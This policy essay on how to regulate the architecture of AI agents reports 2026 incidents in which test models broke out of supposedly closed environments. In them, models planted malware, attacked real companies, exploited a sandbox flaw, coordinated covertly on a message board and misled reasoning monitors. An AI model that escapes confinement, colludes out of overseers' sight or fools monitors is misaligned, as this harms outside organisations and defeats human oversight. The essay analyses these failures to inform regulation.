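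Software would therefore have to do most of the installation checks. It would look for tools outside the gateway, missing rules and broad permissions, and refer unclear cases to a person. It could run again whenever a company added a tool or widened a permission, whereas an annual audit, like those Illinois will require of frontier developers, could leave a dangerous setting undetected for months.

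## Whether a required design would survive more capable agents

In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a security test that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic did not discover this until August. Models from Meta, Google and OpenAI also entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. These incidents are useful evidence about architecture rules because the models were skilled enough to exploit gaps in their confinement.

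### What went wrong in the tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's models playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a model has to break into another machine on a test network and retrieve secret information. The network should have been closed so that the models couldn't affect anyone outside it. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

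The four incidents involved four models and seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and found no way to.

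Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July after reviewing 141,006 runs. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside testing company. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. According to IBM, Irregular said that Meta's case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Willison links to a report in which Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

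A rule requiring isolation would have changed little by itself, because isolation was already the plan. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's description of a "failure of operational security" and attributes it to a misunderstanding. Both companies could have signed a statement in good faith that the network was closed.

A rule requiring developers to test the isolation would probably have helped. Before each run, ordinary software inside the test environment could try to contact an outside address and block the run if it got a response. The check would take seconds and wouldn't depend on anyone's understanding of the setup. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

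The same check would not have prevented OpenAI's incident. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. The check also would not have helped when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

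In these incidents, the models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it includes in its public products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would break into a stranger's computer, but they do show a good deal about how confinement fails.

### Four ways a rule can go out of date

Developers may stop building agents in the way a rule assumes. A rule written for an assistant with fixed tools might forbid the component that reads email from using the payment tool. An agent that writes its own programs may not need that tool to pay someone, so it could comply with the rule's wording and still do what the drafters wanted to prevent. Coglianese and Crum describe a similar problem with banning AI developers from using race as a variable, since a model can still learn to discriminate from correlated information,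 such as zip codes.

The amount of work lost to a rule can also grow too large to accept, even if the rule blocks a smaller share of the agent's jobs than before. Suppose a restriction stops an agent from finishing 20% of its jobs, each of which would take a person an hour, so the average loss is 12 minutes of work per job. If a better agent takes on eight-hour jobs and the restriction stops only 13% of them, the average loss rises to about an hour. Even with the restriction, the user gets far more from the new agent than from the old one. But the pressure for exemptions will probably grow, because each blocked job is now a day's work instead of an hour's.

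Human approval has the same problem. An agent that needs one approval for each hour's worth of work will interrupt its user eight times during an eight-hour job, which makes careless approvals more likely.

A more skilled agent may find a flaw in the software that confines it, even if that software held the previous model for a year. Fortune (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. An inspector could have examined and approved that environment beforehand, because nobody yet knew about the flaw.

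Finally, the danger can shift to something the rule does not cover. OpenAI's researchers later found that the two models had used an internal message board to help each other before the break-in, without the company's knowledge. A rule that confined each agent separately would not have covered the message board. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, sees the same conditions in personal agents such as Meta's Muse. Different people run these agents separately, but email and shared documents connect them, which could let a worm (malicious code or text that copies itself from one machine to the next) spread between them.

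### How fast agents are improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. For most tasks, it measures length by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and timing them. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

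In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for m months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The table applies this formula to some processes a regulator might rely on.

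| Process | Time it takes | Growth in time horizon at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year security evaluation | 12 months | 10 times |
| The EU's delay to its rules for uses such as recruitment | 16 months | 22 times |
| One edition of the American model building codes | 36 months | about 1,000 times |

The last figure illustrates the mismatch between the two timetables and is not a forecast. A thousandfold increase would bring the horizon to 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, and no task that long exists to test such a horizon.

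METR's measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, so the error would hardly affect a regulator's timetable.

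*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour are almost equally hard for AI models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this criticism applies more to the early part of the trend.

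A longer horizon does not automatically make a rule obsolete. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizon does not measure how well an agent escapes from a sandbox. A rule that an agent may pay only approved recipients makes as much sense for an agent with a 27-hour horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. A list of approved sandboxes or a pass mark on a set of test attacks would become outdated much sooner.

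### Do limits outside the model last longer?

Supporters of architecture rules can argue that these are the rules most likely to survive. Their argument has three premises:

1. Tests of a model's behaviour lose their value as models change.
2. A limit enforced outside the model works whatever the model intends.
3. Such a limit also works however skilled the model is.

If all three are true, a rule about architecture should outlast a rule about behaviour.

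The evidence for the claim about behavioural tests is strong. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as serious as the company later found. It had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The July review had found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs. The behaviour had looked extremely rare because hardly any runs had created the conditions for it.

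Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30% of the time, so more recent models are not always worse behaved. But they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A regulator that required a behavioural test would have the same difficulty, which would grow as models got better at recognising tests.

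The claim about intentions also holds up well, provided that the limit does not depend on what the model writes. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's investigators used several methods to work out what the model had really concluded, but it is still unclear. A closed connection would have stopped the model whether it was mistaken, reckless or dishonest.

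A model can still influence some checks that run outside it. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real systems were involved. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour. A rule that required only "monitoring outside the model" would have accepted either kind.

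Whether a sandbox holds depends partly on the agent's skill. OpenAI's agent got out because it was good at finding flaws, and a better agent will find more of them. But skill matters less when there is less software to attack. A machine with no network connection gives an agent very little to attack, while a sandbox that filters internet traffic has to interpret everything passing through it, and any mistake in that code is a possible way out. Formal proofs and memory-safe languages can remove some of these mistakes, and developers can use their own strongest models to look for the rest before an agent does.

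McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that OpenAI's incident was mostly a failure of containment, and that 30-year-old security practices still determine how such cases end. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, but the incidents at Anthropic and Meta fit this view because none of the models involved had to defeat a working barrier to reach the internet.

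The argument is partly right. External limits should stay effective for longer than behavioural tests, but each will work only as long as the software enforcing it can withstand the agent it confines. The argument also applies only to agents that can do their jobs within tight limits. A personal assistant that shops online needs internet access, and the UK test shows that the model's own behaviour then matters a great deal. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers of defence.

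### Regulating how companies manage risk

This pace of change supports Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based rules. They compare prescriptive rules to roadside guardrails, which are useful only if the regulator knows where the road goes. They prefer a "leash", a management duty that keeps people watching the technology and revising their plans. A company can then change its precautions without waiting for a legislature.

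Coglianese and Crum's main example of what outside review could add is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before hitting her but failed to classify her correctly, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A design rule could have helped only if someone had foreseen the problem and written the rule to address it.

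Anthropic's response to its incidents supports their case, because the company moved faster than any standards committee could have. Between its first report on 30 July and a second on 31 August, it strengthened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set conditions for outside partners that run models without the usual safeguards.

But Anthropic set those conditions only after its models had broken into other organisations. A management-based rule would have required it to have a plan for containing its models, but a plan that relied on a partner's assurance might have passed. Coglianese and Crum conclude that some form of auditing is necessary to make companies take their plans seriously. An auditor also needs a minimum standard to compare the plan with. Without one, a company can list "we instruct the model not to use the internet" as a control and truthfully report that it applied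 it.

Separate plans can also share a weakness. The article that Willison quotes connects Irregular with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each developer could have had a sensible plan that left isolation details to a specialist, and several would then have depended on the same one. A minimum requirement to test every isolated environment from the inside would have applied to all four developers, whoever ran the tests.

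Small companies may lack the expertise to assess their own risks. Anthropic has researchers who can investigate an incident and redesign its controls within weeks, but the company selling the email assistant that pays invoices may have three engineers and no security specialist. Requiring that company to assess its own risks will not give it the knowledge to do so. A short list of compliant designs would probably help it more, just as standard designs help small builders.

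The disagreement is narrower than the talk of leashes and guardrails suggests. Coglianese and Crum would still expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other car's brakes, because braking is a narrow and well-defined task. Deciding whether a payment may go to a particular account is also narrow. A management duty may be the only practical kind of rule for broader judgments, such as whether an agent has pursued its user's interests sensibly for 27 hours.

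### Writing a rule that can change

Drafters have several ways to make a rule last, and each deals with a different kind of change.

| Device | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Require a property, not a named design | Developers build agents in a new way | Inspectors cannot judge unfamiliar designs |
| Refer to a technical standard | Technical details change but the aim does not | The law keeps citing an old edition |
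| Set an expiry date | A rule has become useless or too expensive | Protection lapses because nobody renewed it |
| Set tiers by the agent's authority | Developers put stronger models into the same jobs | An agent can do more than its permissions suggest |

Requiring a property works best when agents move from using fixed tools to writing code. The rule "No payment to a recipient the user has not approved" covers payments made through a payment tool, a program the agent wrote or a website. The developer might comply by withholding the bank login from the agent and sending every payment through a separate checker. But inspectors would find compliance harder to judge than with a named design, so a regulator would need to publish examples of compliant designs and keep them current.

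Those examples could go in a technical standard, which a specialist committee can revise without a vote in parliament. The law could then refer to one fixed edition or to whatever edition is newest. With a fixed edition, everyone knows what the law requires, but the requirements start to go out of date immediately. Referring to the newest edition keeps the law more current, but it lets the committee change the law by itself, and the companies with the most time to attend its meetings may have the most influence. A reasonable compromise is for each new edition to take effect after a short period in which the regulator can reject it.

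Expiry dates work better for approved designs than for the duty itself. If the whole payment rule expired after two years, a busy legislature might let it lapse, and developers might delay compliance in the hope that it would. The duty could instead be permanent, with each approved design expiring after 18 months unless the regulator renewed it. At their current pace, the time horizons METR measures would grow about 32-fold in that time, so each renewal should test the design against new attacks by the strongest models available.

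Even if approvals expire quickly, an agent could find a flaw in an approved design before then. The regulator would therefore also need the power to suspend a design within days, and a duty to publish its reasons. Britain's failure to act on its 2001 cladding test is a good reason to make publication compulsory.

Tiers by authority attach stricter requirements to agents that can do more damage. Coglianese and Crum suggest a starting question for deciding how closely to regulate an AI tool: "What's the worst that can happen because of the AI?" For agents, a simple version might have four tiers:

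1. The agent reads public material and reports to its user.
2. It reads private data or prepares actions for a person to carry out.
3. It makes changes that someone can easily reverse.
4. It makes payments, deletes records or does other things that are hard to undo.

The first tier might need only basic documentation, while the fourth might need external enforcement, a recent attack test and inspection of each installation. Because the tiers depend on permissions, a developer could put a much stronger model into a first-tier agent without changing its tier. A threshold based on the model's ability would need constant revision. For example, a law covering only models with a time horizon above 27 hours would apply to almost none today but, if the present trend continues, to many within a year or two.

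The 2026 incidents expose a weakness in such tiers, because the models broke into outside systems that nobody had given them authority over. Coglianese and Crum would also let past performance affect how strictly a regulator treats an AI tool, so a model with a record of leaving its sandbox could move up a tier. Drafters should not wait for such a record where the danger is already clear. An agent that can run its own code with open internet access belongs in the top tier, even if its only assigned task is to summarise the news.
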